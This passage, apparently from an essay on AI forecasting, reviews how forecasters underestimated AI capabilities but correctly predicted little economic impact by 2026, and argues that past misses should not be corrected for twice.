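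The scoring is somewhat biased toward finding underestimates, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can be shown to be too low as soon as AI passes the predicted level, but can't be shown to be too high until the year is over. For example, Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 might still turn out too high. But this bias can't explain the misses for 2025, or errors as large as those in mathematics.

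Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there were none. The evidence that they underestimated AI's abilities is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they underestimated its economic effects. Their past errors are a reason to move forecast dates for research abilities earlier, but a weaker reason to do so for milestones such as 5% economic growth.

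Even forecasts of abilities shouldn't be corrected automatically. The misses happened largely because AI progressed faster than people expected, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be. Forecasters can also learn from their errors. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts became more accurate. Correcting such forecasts again would count the same evidence twice.
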